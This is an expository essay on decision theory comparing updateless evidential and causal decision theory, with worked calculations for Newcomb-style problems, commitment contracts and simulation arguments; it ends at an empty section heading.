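# Where updateless evidential and updateless causal decision theory disagree, and why the timing of the evaluation matters

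## The two theories and what an ex ante point fixes

Updateless evidential decision theory and updateless causal decision theory are two rules for rational choice. An agent that follows either one ranks complete plans from an earlier standpoint, before it has seen the evidence it will act on. It then carries out the highest-ranked plan, even if another act looks best when the time comes to act. The evidential theory ranks a plan by the outcomes one should expect on learning that the agent has it, while the causal theory ranks it by the outcomes that adopting it would bring about. The two theories usually rank the same plan first. When they don't, their verdicts can also depend on how early the standpoint is.

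Both rules extend theories about single acts, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT), which philosophers have debated since the 1970s.

### Supposing an act in two ways

EDT and CDT agree that a rational agent maximises expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the option. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam or have fun. If she studies, passing is worth 1 to her and failing −8; if she has fun, passing is worth 5 and failing −2. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she has fun. The expected utility of studying is 1 × 0.9 − 8 × 0.1 = 0.1 and that of having fun is 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6, so she should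 study.

EDT and CDT interpret "if" differently. EDT uses the conditional probability P(o | a), the credence in outcome o given that the agent does a, which equals P(o and a) divided by P(a). CDT uses the probability that o would result if the agent were to do a. The student gets the same answer either way, because studying is correlated with passing only by helping to cause it. But correlation can arise in other ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias, where heads on the first toss is evidence of heads on the second but doesn't influence it. An act can likewise be evidence of something the agent cares about without influencing it. The standard case is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already filled a box or left it empty based on a forecast of the agent's choice.

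Causal decision theorists have proposed several ways to make "would result" precise. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use the method of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent's model consists of a probability distribution and a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. Pearl's do-operator, written do(a), sets the variable for the act to a and recomputes the probabilities of everything downstream. Everything else keeps its probability, including whatever may have caused the act. Ordinary conditioning, by contrast, also treats the act as evidence about its causes.

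The word "conditional" is confusing in this field because EDT and CDT use it for different quantities. EDT uses conditional probabilities. CDT uses the probabilities of counterfactual conditionals, which have the form "if a were done, o would result". Robert Stalnaker suggested this replacement in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked it out in 1978. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with a rational agent who may pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Given that she picked up the $1, she probably had a good reason, perhaps that a stranger nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she were to pick up the $1 instead of the $100, she would just be $99 worse off.

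### From acts to policies

A policy, written π, is a rule that assigns an act to each thing the agent might observe. "Take the umbrella if the sky is grey, otherwise leave it" is a policy. The time from which an agent ranks its policies is the ex ante point. It may be a real moment in the agent's past or a hypothetical one. With P for the beliefs held at that point and U for utility, and with the sums running over outcomes o, the two updateless theories choose the policy that maximises

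Evid(π) = Σ U(o) · P(o | π)  (updateless EDT)

Caus(π) = Σ U(o) · P(o | do(π))  (updateless CDT)

An updateful agent, by contrast, first updates on everything it has observed and then uses the resulting beliefs to rank the acts still available to it.

This way of choosing goes back to Wei Dai, a computer engineer, who posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* on the forum LessWrong. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates the post to 13 August 2009 and notes that the name "updateless decision theory" came later. Wei Dai pictured the agent as an algorithm S with access to its own source code. When S receives an input X, it considers all the programs it cares about, works out how they would run under each output it could return, and returns the output with the best expected results. It does not do a Bayesian update on X. Programs that do not depend on what S returns for X do not affect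 the comparison, so S can ignore them without setting their probabilities to zero.

This first version still optimised one output at a time. A later post, *UDT1.01*, quotes Wei Dai as saying that he had expected these separate choices to produce the best overall strategy, but then found an apparent counterexample. In a simple case of the problem, an agent sees how a coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but it gets nothing if its choice differs from the one it would have made had the coin landed the other way. If the agent optimises each choice separately and expects its counterpart to choose $10, it will choose $10 too, whereas an agent that compares whole policies will choose $20 however the coin lands.

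*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) gives the repaired version. Before looking at any input, the algorithm computes EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E) for every mapping f from inputs to outputs, where E ranges over the ways the world might go and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f. The algorithm finds the best mapping, f\*, and on receiving X it returns f\*(X). As in the older theories, the "if" in the definition of M can be read evidentially or causally.

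Wei Dai reads updateless decision theory evidentially. He would have the agent condition on the statement that its source code produces a given policy, using a probability distribution that represents uncertainty about both logical and empirical facts, and he has said that he finds this simpler than the causal alternative. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory instead keeps CDT's do-operator but applies it to the output of the agent's decision function rather than to the physical act. (Their equations range over acts, though they say they prefer a version that ranges over policies.) This requires a graph of what depends on the output of a mathematical function, including what would follow if the function returned something other than its actual output. Neither approach is finished. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet knows how to construct such a graph in general, and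 the evidential version of their theory that they mention lacks a definition of probability conditional on a false logical sentence.

Abram Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* defines both theories without settling any of this. Updateless EDT follows the policy that an ordinary EDT agent would choose as soon as it came into existence, and updateless CDT follows the policy that an ordinary CDT agent would choose at that point. Demski reported that the common wisdom around him favoured the causal version, but he did not think anyone had adequately established that preference.

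### Where the two values part

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, put EDT and CDT into a common form that makes the difference easy to isolate. They divide the facts that bear on the payoff into those that lie causally downstream of the choice and those that do not. Let K stand for a full specification of the facts that the choice does not cause, the settled factors. Settled need not mean past: tomorrow's weather is settled in this sense if the agent can do nothing about it. Carried over from acts to policies, and with sums now running over the possible K, their equations become

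Evid(π) = Σ P(K | π) · E[U | K, π]

Caus(π) = Σ P(K) · E[U | K, π]

The term E[U | K, π] is the expected utility of the policy once K is given. It is the same number in both lines, provided that K is detailed enough for any remaining link between policy and outcome to run through what the policy causes. Subtracting one line from the other gives

Evid(π) − Caus(π) = Σ [P(K | π) − P(K)] · E[U | K, π]

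The bracket is how much the agent would revise its credence in K on learning that it has policy π. If the policy is no evidence about K, every bracket is zero and the two values are equal. They are also equal if the payoff is the same whichever K obtains, because the brackets add up to zero. The two values can therefore differ only if some factor that the choice does not cause correlates with the policy and affects the payoff.

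That is necessary for disagreement but not quite sufficient, because the theories might assign different values to the policies and still rank them in the same order. Suppose policy α brings $1,000 more than policy β whatever K is, while a further $1,000,000 depends on K alone. Updateless CDT prefers α. Updateless EDT prefers β if the million is more than 0.1 percentage points likelier given β than given α, because a 0.1-point increase in the chance of a million is worth $1,000. A weak correlation is enough here because the amount that depends on K is so much larger than the $1,000 difference between the policies. If only $1,500 depended on K, it would have to be more than 66⅔ percentage points likelier given β.

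The agent's opinion of itself also matters, because P(K) is the average of P(K | π) over all policies, weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is to have each one. An agent nearly certain that it has α will find almost no gap between the two values of α. The gap appears for policies it considers unlikely. A policy with probability zero has no conditional expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares have their evidential agent exclude such options, and they repeat Wolfgang Spohn's 1977 observation that extreme enough prior beliefs can lead an agent of this kind to choose any option. CDT's values do not depend on P(π) in this way, provided the probabilities of the settled factors stay the same.

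According to an old argument, the brackets tend to vanish for an agent that knows itself well. Suppose some hidden condition prompts an act by first producing a desire for it. An agent who notices the desire already has the evidence about the condition, and acting on the desire adds none. Schwarz explains that philosophers call this the tickle defence of EDT, after the noticeable "tickle" it relies on. Demski considers a general version, in which an ideal agent that could condition on every input to its own decision would find no difference between EDT and CDT, and CDT is a correction for agents that cannot condition on every input. He calls this plausible but does not claim to have proved it.

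### Two things that change when the point moves

An ex ante point fixes what the agent has learned, and therefore the probabilities P. It also fixes what the agent's choice can cause, and therefore which factors are settled and which are effects. Demski's moment of birth fixes both at once, which makes them easy to confuse.

The evidential value of a policy, Evid(π), contains no causal information. If the event of having the policy stays the same, moving the ex ante point can change Evid(π) only by changing what the agent knows. Moving the point can change Caus(π) in that way too, but also by changing which facts the policy can still affect. Suppose that on Tuesday somebody secretly inspects the agent's policy and decides on that basis whether to send the agent money. The agent learns nothing on Tuesday, so updateless EDT ranks the policies the same way on Wednesday as on Monday. Updateless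 CDT may reverse its ranking, because the decision about the money is an effect of the policy when evaluated on Monday but is already settled on Wednesday.

A change in knowledge can also matter on its own. Isaacs and Levinstein designed a case, Torture, as an objection to ordinary EDT. John's captors toss a fair coin and will free him on heads or torture him on tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red with probability 0.9 after tails and green with probability 0.9 after heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later round shows red. The captors then erase his memory, and he is certain that he decides the same way every time he sees red.

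John now sees a red light. Given that he does not pay, his credence that he faces torture is 0.9. Given that he pays, this may be the second round with a rigged light, so red is weaker evidence and his credence is between 0.5 and 0.9. He cares far more about avoiding torture than about keeping a dollar, so EDT recommends paying. CDT recommends keeping the dollar, because nothing John does affects the coin.

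If we instead rank John's policies from a point before the first light, his policy is no evidence about how the fair coin landed. P(tails | π) is 0.5 for either policy, and every bracket in the difference formula is zero. Paying on red costs him $1.09 on average over the two rounds and gains him nothing, so updateless EDT and updateless CDT both reject it. John cannot influence the coin from either standpoint, so the evidential verdict changes only because his information does, and the causal verdict stays the same.

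Isaacs and Levinstein grant that their reasoning fails under the Relevance Limiting Thesis, the view that self-locating evidence should not by itself change one's credence about what the world is like. The verdict from the earlier point does not depend on whether that thesis is true, because before the first light John has no doubt about which round he is in. Whatever the case proves against ordinary EDT, it is not an objection to an updateless EDT agent that evaluates from this ex ante point.

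Functional decision theory makes both changes without going back in time. Yudkowsky and Soares list two differences between their theory and CDT. First, their agent intervenes on the output of its decision function, so an accurate prediction made yesterday counts as depending on today's choice. This takes the place of an earlier causal position. Second, the agent responds to an observation by changing which output it intervenes on, whereas a CDT agent would condition on the observation. This takes the place of earlier beliefs. Isaacs and Levinstein accordingly find that the theory's expected utility has the same equation as CDT's, with a different list of what belongs in K.

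Moving the ex ante point earlier does not always make the theories agree. Suppose a factor helped shape the agent's policy and also affects its payoff directly. The policy does not cause that factor, however early the agent evaluates it. If the agent's beliefs at the ex ante point still correlate the policy with the factor, the bracket is nonzero, and updateless EDT and updateless CDT can disagree even at the first moment of the agent's existence.

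## Newcomb's problem when the prediction comes before or after the ex ante point

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it expected one-boxing. Philosophers have disagreed about the problem since Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) cites a 2009 survey with 931 responses, in which 31.4% of philosophers favoured two-boxing and 21.3% favoured one-boxing.

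The agent observes nothing before it chooses, so if we leave out randomising it has just two policies. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever policy the agent has. The evidential values are

Evid(one-box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Evid(two-box) = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Updateless EDT therefore one-boxes, and would do so with any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate. The time at which the agent ranks its policies doesn't change this, because the agent learns nothing about the opaque box before choosing.

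For updateless CDT the timing is decisive. Suppose the predictor scans the agent and fills the box on Monday, and the agent chooses on Thursday. From an ex ante point on Tuesday, the content of the box is a settled factor. If q is the agent's credence that the box is full,

Caus(one-box) = $1,000,000 × q

Caus(two-box) = $1,000,000 × q + $1,000

Two-boxing has a causal value $1,000 higher than one-boxing, whatever the agent's credence q that the box is full. With q = 0.5, the causal value is $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing. Learning that it one-boxes would raise the agent's credence in a full box from 0.5 to 0.99, so the evidential value of one-boxing is 0.49 × $1,000,000 = $490,000 higher than its causal value.

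If the ex ante point is Sunday instead, it comes before the predictor reads the agent's policy on Monday, so the content of the box is an effect of the policy. P(full | do(one-box)) is 0.99 and P(full | do(two-box)) is 0.01. The causal values are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as the evidential values, so updateless CDT one-boxes.

An agent might not know whether the scan has happened yet. Let t be its credence that the scan is still to come. One-boxing gains $979,000 on average if the scan is still to come and loses $1,000 if it has already happened, so updateless CDT one-boxes whenever t × $979,000 exceeds (1 − t) × $1,000. This holds once t is a little over 0.1%, so the causal agent two-boxes only when it is almost certain that it is too late to influence the prediction.

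### Early beliefs are not enough

Updateless CDT one-boxes from Sunday because it evaluates an intervention that comes before the scan. Disregarding what it has learned since that ex ante point would not be enough to change the verdict. Suppose that on Thursday an ordinary CDT agent goes back to its Sunday beliefs but still asks what it would cause by taking one box or both on Thursday. Two-boxing is still worth $1,000 more, because this is true for every value of q, including the one its Sunday beliefs supply. In the opaque version of the problem, the agent has learned nothing relevant since Sunday that it could disregard.

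Choosing whole policies does not by itself make a causal agent one-box either. Everitt and colleagues study agents that act and observe in turn, in a world with a hidden state that precedes the agent's first move and can influence both its acts and its observations. They compare a causal agent that intervenes on its next act with one that intervenes on all its remaining acts at once, and prove that the two always expect the same next observation. Intervening on a future act gives no evidence about the hidden state, so intervening on more acts does not change what the agent expects to observe next. If the content of the opaque box is part of the hidden state, a causal agent that chooses its whole policy at the first step will still plan to two-box.

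### Predictors that read genes, and a coin that stands in for a predictor

For CDT to one-box, the ex ante point must come before the information the predictor uses is fixed, which may be well before the prediction itself. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a predictor that bases its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth. This predictor might not fill the box until the agent is forty, but no commitment the agent makes after birth affects the genes it was born with, so CDT two-boxes from every ex ante point after birth, while EDT still one-boxes.

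Cooper and colleagues note that one could go back further and imagine the agent, before its birth, intervening on its genes to determine whether they lead it to one-box. Updateless CDT also one-boxes from that standpoint. But no actual agent has ever occupied it, and a causal decision theorist may reasonably ask why an evaluation from it should matter. Cooper and colleagues avoid the issue by defining ex ante value evidentially. They point out that this equals the causal value from a standpoint at which all the dependence on the policy is causal.

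Even that standpoint may not exist. In the forum post *Did EDT get it right all along?*, Treutlein (2017) looks for a case in which nothing the agent could do at any time would influence the box. Caspar Oesterheld's earlier Two-Boxing Gene problem came close. In it, Omega, the usual name in this literature for a flawless predictor, looks only at a gene that correlates with the choice. According to Treutlein, Wei Dai objected that the correlation might depend on the agents' decision theory. If Omega had learned which genes go with which choices by studying agents, updateless agents could commit to one-boxing and so determine that the genes they carry correlate with one-boxing.

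Treutlein's Coin Flip Creation problem removes this possibility. Omega tells the agent that it flipped a coin on the day it created the agent. On heads, Omega put $1,000,000 in the opaque box and made an agent that would one-box in this problem. On tails, it left the box empty and made an agent that would two-box. The agent doesn't know how Omega fixed its choice. Omega may have installed a particular decision theory or added a single hard-coded rule.

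Given that the agent one-boxes, the coin certainly landed heads, so the evidential values are $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. The coin is a settled factor with probability 0.5, so the causal values are $500,000 and $501,000. So far this is Newcomb's problem evaluated after the prediction. Moving the ex ante point before the flip doesn't change the causal result. An intervention that sets the policy to one-boxing cuts the arrow from the coin to the policy but leaves the arrow from the coin to the box, so the chance of a full box is still 0.5 and an updateless CDT agent still two-boxes. In the DNA case, the agent could at least imagine choosing the genes. To get the same result here, it would have to choose how the coin lands, which isn't a policy.

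Treutlein says that updatelessness seems to make no difference in this problem, since before the flip there is a 50% chance of becoming either kind of agent and nobody can affect the coin. He is right about the verdicts, but the reason must be different for updateless EDT, which doesn't need to affect the coin. Beliefs from before the flip already include the perfect correlation between heads and one-boxing, so conditioning on the policy gives the same $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing as it does later.

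In his next version, Omega flips the coin and creates the agent as before, but then simulates the agent's decision and fills the box according to the simulation. All the probabilities stay the same. Updateless CDT evaluated from the moment of creation now one-boxes, because the policy causes the simulated choice, which causes the million to be in the box. Treutlein expects updateless decision theory to switch in this way, and finds it odd that the best choice should change when the correlation between choice and payoff does not.

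A causal theory has to allow such switches. Everitt and colleagues show that any of their models can be replaced with one that has a single possible hidden state and gives the same probabilities for acts and observations. The evidential agents behave identically in both models. The causal agent behaves differently in the new model wherever it had disagreed with the evidential agent that conditions on its next act. The observable probabilities therefore do not determine what CDT recommends, and anyone who thinks they should has a reason to reject CDT wherever the ex ante point is placed.

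Other readers rejected Treutlein's conclusion, including one in a later post, *No, EDT did not get it right all along*. In the comments on the original post, one reader imagines three teachers, one for CDT, one for EDT and one for a decision theory that reasons about the outputs of algorithms. Each raises two orphans made by Omega, one from a heads flip and one from tails. Every teacher ends up with one rich pupil and one poor one, so what they teach makes no difference to the money. Treutlein replies that if teaching could change what the pupils do, it would destroy their correlation with the coin. If it can't, Omega's design already settles which lessons each pupil will accept. The teachers are in effect performing Pearl's intervention by setting the policy from outside, and their results are what CDT predicts. Treutlein claims that an agent deciding for itself is in a different position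 from a teacher.

Another commenter objects that Omega could never put an agent that always one-boxes in the tails case, and distrusts problems that exclude some decision procedures. This is also a problem for updateless EDT, which can compare the two policies only if it gives both a positive probability. An agent that understands its own code well enough to be sure it will one-box can already infer that the coin landed heads.

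The evidential recommendation also depends on whose money the agent cares about. Treutlein considers a quantum coin that produces both outcomes, in different branches of the world. An agent that cares only about its own branch still one-boxes on evidential grounds, but an agent that cares equally about the agents in all branches is indifferent. Whatever it does, half of them will be one-boxers with a million and half will be two-boxers with a thousand.

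The evidential agent can also end up taking both boxes. A commenter describes a predictor that examined the agent ten years ago and worked out only what the agent would have done then. If the agent has since studied decision theory and its old disposition no longer indicates its present one, a full box is equally likely given either policy. Updateless EDT then takes the extra $1,000, as CDT does. If the predictor had also foreseen the studying, its prediction would be as informative as one made ten minutes ago.

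### Paying for a binding contract

A causal agent that can't adopt a policy directly may be willing to pay to commit itself to one. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that charges it a further $2,000 if it two-boxes. Once it has signed, one-boxing is better by $1,000, because the penalty exceeds the $1,000 in the extra box. If the agent signs before the prediction, the predictor foresees one-boxing and fills the opaque box.

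The paper calculates the values for a predictor with a 1% error rate. It defines two evidential agents for sequential choices, one that conditions on its next act and one that conditions on its whole remaining policy, but the values are the same for both in this problem.

| Policy | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, then one-box | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Sign, then two-box | $699,000 | $699,000 |
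| Refuse, then one-box | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Refuse, then two-box | $11,000 | $501,000 |

The evidential agents refuse the contract and one-box. They would one-box anyway, so the contract would cost them $300,000 and raise their expected winnings by only $10,000. The causal agent signs and one-boxes, because it expects $700,000 with the contract and only $501,000 without it.

The $501,000 figure depends on the model's assumption of even odds that the box is full. A causal agent that foresees that it will two-box, and knows how accurate the predictor is, should put the probability of a full box at about 1% and expect only $11,000 if it refuses the contract. It would then be willing to pay up to $989,000 for the contract, compared with $499,000 at even odds.

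Once the predictor has filled the box or left it empty, the same agent won't pay anything. Signing can no longer affect whether the box contains the million, and signing and then one-boxing would leave the agent $301,000 worse off than refusing and two-boxing. The evidential agents still refuse, for the same reason as before the prediction.

Updateless CDT also rejects the contract when policies are evaluated from before the prediction. It ranks "refuse, then one-box" first, at $990,000, because the predictor will read that policy and usually fill the box. This ranking assumes that the agent will still follow the policy when it faces the boxes. An ordinary CDT agent can't rely on doing so, so it pays $300,000 for a contract that will give it a reason to one-box at that point.

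### An agent scanned twice

A CDT agent might also rewrite its own code or write a successor's. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes a CDT agent that writes a successor, called Son of CDT, which it expects to face Newcomb's problem. The CDT agent chooses whichever code will have the best effects from the moment of writing onwards. This is equivalent to ranking policies by updateless CDT with the ex ante point at the moment of writing, and the resulting behaviour differs from that of both a consistent one-boxer and a consistent two-boxer.

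Suppose two predictors, each 99% accurate, set up a separate pair of boxes for the same agent. The early predictor scans the agent on Monday and fills or leaves empty its opaque box straight away. The agent fixes its policy on Tuesday. The late predictor scans it on Wednesday and then prepares its own boxes. On Thursday the agent chooses from both pairs. If on Tuesday it gives even odds that the early predictor's opaque box is full, the four policies have these values:

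| Early predictor's boxes | Late predictor's boxes | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | $1,980,000 | $1,490,000 |
| Two-box | One-box | $1,001,000 | $1,491,000 |
| One-box | Two-box | $1,001,000 | $511,000 |
| Two-box | Two-box | $22,000 | $512,000 |

Updateless EDT one-boxes with both predictors. Updateless CDT two-boxes with the early predictor and one-boxes with the late one, even though by Thursday both have made their predictions and the two pairs of boxes look alike. Updateless CDT would have one-boxed both times if the agent had fixed its policy on Sunday, and two-boxed both times if the agent had waited until Wednesday night.

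Updateless CDT's choice depends on whether the policy can causally affect the prediction, and the date of the prediction is only a rough guide to that. If the late predictor based its Wednesday forecast on a copy of the agent made on Monday, the Tuesday policy could not affect the forecast, and updateless CDT would two-box in that case too.

Critics of CDT regard the split as arbitrary. The agent treats two equally accurate forecasts of its behaviour differently because of the day it happened to fix its policy. It also earns less than a consistent one-boxer, averaging $1,001,000 rather than $1,980,000 when both predictors are right 99% of the time. A causal decision theorist can reply that the early predictor's million was already there or missing on Tuesday, so no policy adopted that day could have improved on the split. On this view, the consistent one-boxer was richer because of the kind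 of agent it already was on Monday.

### If the agent might be the predictor's simulation

There is a causal argument for one-boxing that needs no earlier standpoint at all. The predictor may forecast the choice by simulating the agent, and a good enough simulation would not know that it was one. An agent facing the boxes should then give some credence to being the simulation. If it is, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the box and is worth $1,000,000 more than two-boxing. If it is the real agent, one-boxing costs it $1,000. With a credence of one half in each, Cooper and colleagues calculate the advantage of one-boxing as

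0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

Any credence above 1 in 1,001 would be enough, for much the same reason that a small chance of an unfinished scan was enough earlier. The argument assumes that the agent, if it is the simulation, cares how much money the real agent gets.

Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* also gets one-boxing from a broadly causal theory, but its agent chooses the output of a computation, as in functional decision theory. Cooper and colleagues point out that such an agent influences both the prediction and the physical choice. In the simulation argument, the agent influences only one of them and doesn't know which.

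The credence needs more care when the predictor is less reliable. Cooper and colleagues consider one that is right 75% of the time, so one-boxing has an ex ante value of $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. In their model, the predictor tosses a coin. On tails it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation one-boxes, and on heads it fills the box at random. The agent therefore faces the boxes once on heads and twice on tails, once as a simulation and once for real. This is the structure of the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about what to believe when the same experience may happen once or twice.

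Philosophers give two main answers to that puzzle. Halfers say that the agent was going to face the boxes however the coin landed, so its credence in tails should stay at 1/2, which gives it a credence of 1/4 in being the simulation. Thirders count the expected number of agents in each position, which makes tails twice as likely as heads and gives the agent a credence of 1/3 in being the simulation. With stakes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, it hardly matters who is right, because the expected payoff of one-boxing is higher by $249,250 on the halfer's credence and by about $332,667 on the thirder's.

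Whether the agent is a halfer or a thirder matters when the amounts are closer together. Suppose the opaque box might hold $2,500 instead of $1 million. One-boxing is still better ex ante, at $1,875 against $1,625. A thirder who follows CDT finds one-boxing better by about $167, but a halfer who follows CDT finds it worse by $125 and takes both boxes. The thirder's figure is always the ex ante difference divided by the expected number of times the agent chooses, which here is $250 divided by 1.5.

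Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved a general version of this in 1997 for problems in which everything that depends on the agent's policy is an exact copy of the agent. In such problems, CDT with thirding always permits the policy that is best ex ante. Cooper and colleagues consider looser dependence, representing each predictor or similar agent by a function from the agent's policy, which may involve randomising, to the other party's behaviour. They prove that CDT with thirding permits the best policy if that behaviour could have come from running some fixed number of independent simulations of the agent and applying a rule to their choices. If the function is merely continuous, they can approximate it with more and more simulations, and some sequence of policies that CDT permits in the approximations approaches the best ones.

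Their most general method requires only a differentiable function, not simulations. It adjusts the agent's credence in being each of the other parties according to how that party's behaviour responds to small changes in the agent's policy. They prove that CDT then permits a policy exactly when no small shift towards any single act would raise the policy's ex ante value, a condition the best policy always meets.

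CDT can also permit bad policies. A policy counts as permitted if an agent who expects to follow it has no reason to deviate, and several policies can meet that condition. In one of the paper's examples, two twins have robbed a bank and each must decide whether to testify against the other. One twin decides twice, with her memory erased in between, and tends to choose as her sister would. If the other twin stays silent with probability p, the twin who decides twice stays silent each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. The best policy is to stay silent about 88% of the time. CDT permits this policy, but it also permits two others, which are to always testify and to stay silent about 36% of the time. The 36% policy has the lowest ex ante value of any policy. By my arithmetic from the paper's payoffs, the best policy is worth about 2.19 and the worst about 1.68. Ranking policies from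 an ex ante point would have excluded the worst one.

The ex ante value in these proofs is the evidential one. The results therefore give a causal decision theorist a way to agree with updateless EDT without adopting its conditional probabilities, provided the self-locating beliefs are reasonable. How reasonable they are depends on the predictor. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with an accurate prediction of itself even if nobody ran a simulation, on the grounds that only behaviour and function matter to whether something counts as the agent. This view has some appeal if the predictor works through the agent's reasoning step by step, but much less if the predictor reads a gene, or in Coin Flip Creation, where the agent would have to think that it might be a coin.

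The method also has limits that no choice of beliefs can remove. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, an agent will receive a bottle of wine. The day before, a predictor works out whether there is any chance that the agent will drink it, and poisons the wine if there is. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking 0 and drinking poisoned wine −100. The best policy is never to drink. But an agent that expects to follow this policy believes that the wine is safe, so if it is the real agent, it would do better to drink. If it is instead somehow in the predictor's position, its act makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink. CDT therefore recommends drinking as long as the agent gives any credence to being real. The problem arises because the predictor responds differently to a zero chance of drinking than to even the smallest positive chance.

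They also assume that the agent and its simulation can randomise independently. Their counterexample is a version of the adversarial offer, which *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) used to argue that CDT can lose money voluntarily. The agent may buy one of two boxes for $1 or buy neither. A predictor has simulated the agent and put $3 in whichever box the simulation did not take, or in a random box if the simulation took neither. If the agent and simulation can randomise independently, the best policy is to pick a box at random, which earns 50 cents on average, and CDT with thirding permits it. If they can't, the real agent always makes the same choice as its simulation, so any box it buys is empty and the best policy is to buy neither. But an agent that expects to buy neither also expects the $3 to be in a random box, so it values each $1 box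 at $1.50. CDT therefore recommends buying unless the agent is certain that it is the simulation.

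## Problems in which the agent sees something before acting

In the opaque version of Newcomb's problem, moving the ex ante point never changed what updateless EDT recommended, because the agent learned nothing about the box before choosing. If the agent does learn something first, moving the point can change updateless EDT's recommendation too. That change happens when the point passes the moment the agent acquires the evidence. Updateless CDT's recommendation usually changes earlier, when the point passes the moment the fact that correlates with the policy is settled. The two theories can therefore disagree if the ex ante point falls between those moments.

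### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version of Newcomb's problem from Gary Drescher's work in which both boxes are transparent. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds $1,000,000 if the predictor predicted that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. Otherwise, box B is empty. The predictor is right 99% of the time.

A policy now has to say what the agent does when box B is full and what it does when box B is empty. The second part is easy. The forecast concerns only the agent's response to two full boxes, so an agent looking at an empty box B may as well take the $1,000. That leaves two policies worth comparing. "Leave" gives up the $1,000 if box B is full, and "take" never gives it up. Before the predictor examines the agent, their values are

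Leave: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Take: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Both theories give these values, since at this point the policy causes the forecast.

Now put the ex ante point after the prediction but before the agent looks. Updateless EDT keeps the same values, because the agent has learned nothing. For updateless CDT the content of box B is now a settled factor. If f is the agent's credence that it is full,

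Caus(leave) = $1,000,000 × f + $1,000 × (1 − f)

Caus(take) = $1,001,000 × f + $1,000 × (1 − f)

Taking the $1,000 is better by $1,000 × f, because the two policies lead to different acts only if box B is full, which has probability f. With opaque boxes the difference was always $1,000. A causal agent that foresees that it will take the $1,000, and so puts f at 1%, still prefers taking it, but only by $10.

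On either theory, once the agent has seen the million, leaving the $1,000 is worth $1,000,000 and taking it is worth $1,001,000. The table uses f = 0.5 for the causal values in the middle row.

| Ex ante point | Evidential value (leave / take) | Causal value (leave / take) | Which theory leaves the $1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | $990,010 / $11,000 | $990,010 / $11,000 | Both |
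| After the prediction, before looking | $990,010 / $11,000 | $500,500 / $501,000 | EDT only |
| After seeing box B full | $1,000,000 / $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 / $1,001,000 | Neither |

Updateless EDT changes its recommendation in the last row because P(full | π) is now 1 for both policies. The policy still correlates with the forecast in general, but the agent already knows what the forecast was.

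The evidence has to be almost conclusive to have this effect. Suppose the agent can't see into box B but hears that it is full from an informant who is right 99% of the time, and the predictor forecast what the agent would do on hearing this. The agent's credence that the box is full is about 99.99% given that it leaves the $1,000, but only 50% given that it takes the money, because then either the predictor or the informant must have made a mistake, and the two mistakes are equally likely. EDT still leaves the $1,000, and would take it only if the informant made fewer than about one mistake in 99,000 reports.

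Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT and EDT agents would both commit to leaving the $1,000 if they knew about the problem in advance. A CDT agent would have to know before the prediction. In the middle row of the table, an ordinary EDT agent would still pay up to $979,010 for a binding commitment, while a CDT agent would refuse even a free one.

Functional decision theory has no such deadline, because it treats the forecast as depending on what the agent's decision function returns when both boxes are full. If the function returned "take the $1,000", the predictor would probably have left the million out of box B. The agent therefore leaves the $1,000, even though it is certain that the million is there.

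Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people find this strange and would take both boxes. They reply that Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure and often produces the opposite intuition. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she is going to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce payment but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, the hitchhiker gains nothing by paying, so CDT and EDT both recommend refusing. If survival is worth $1,000,000, the values for this problem are those in the table minus $1,000 each. The middle row corresponds to the moment when the driver has decided but hasn't yet announced the decision. Evaluated from that moment, updateless EDT recommends paying on arrival and updateless CDT recommends refusing.

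The comparison shows that intuitions about such cases depend on the framing, but it doesn't show which intuition to give up. A person who feels bound to pay the driver may be moved by gratitude, which nobody owes the predictor.

### Paying not to look

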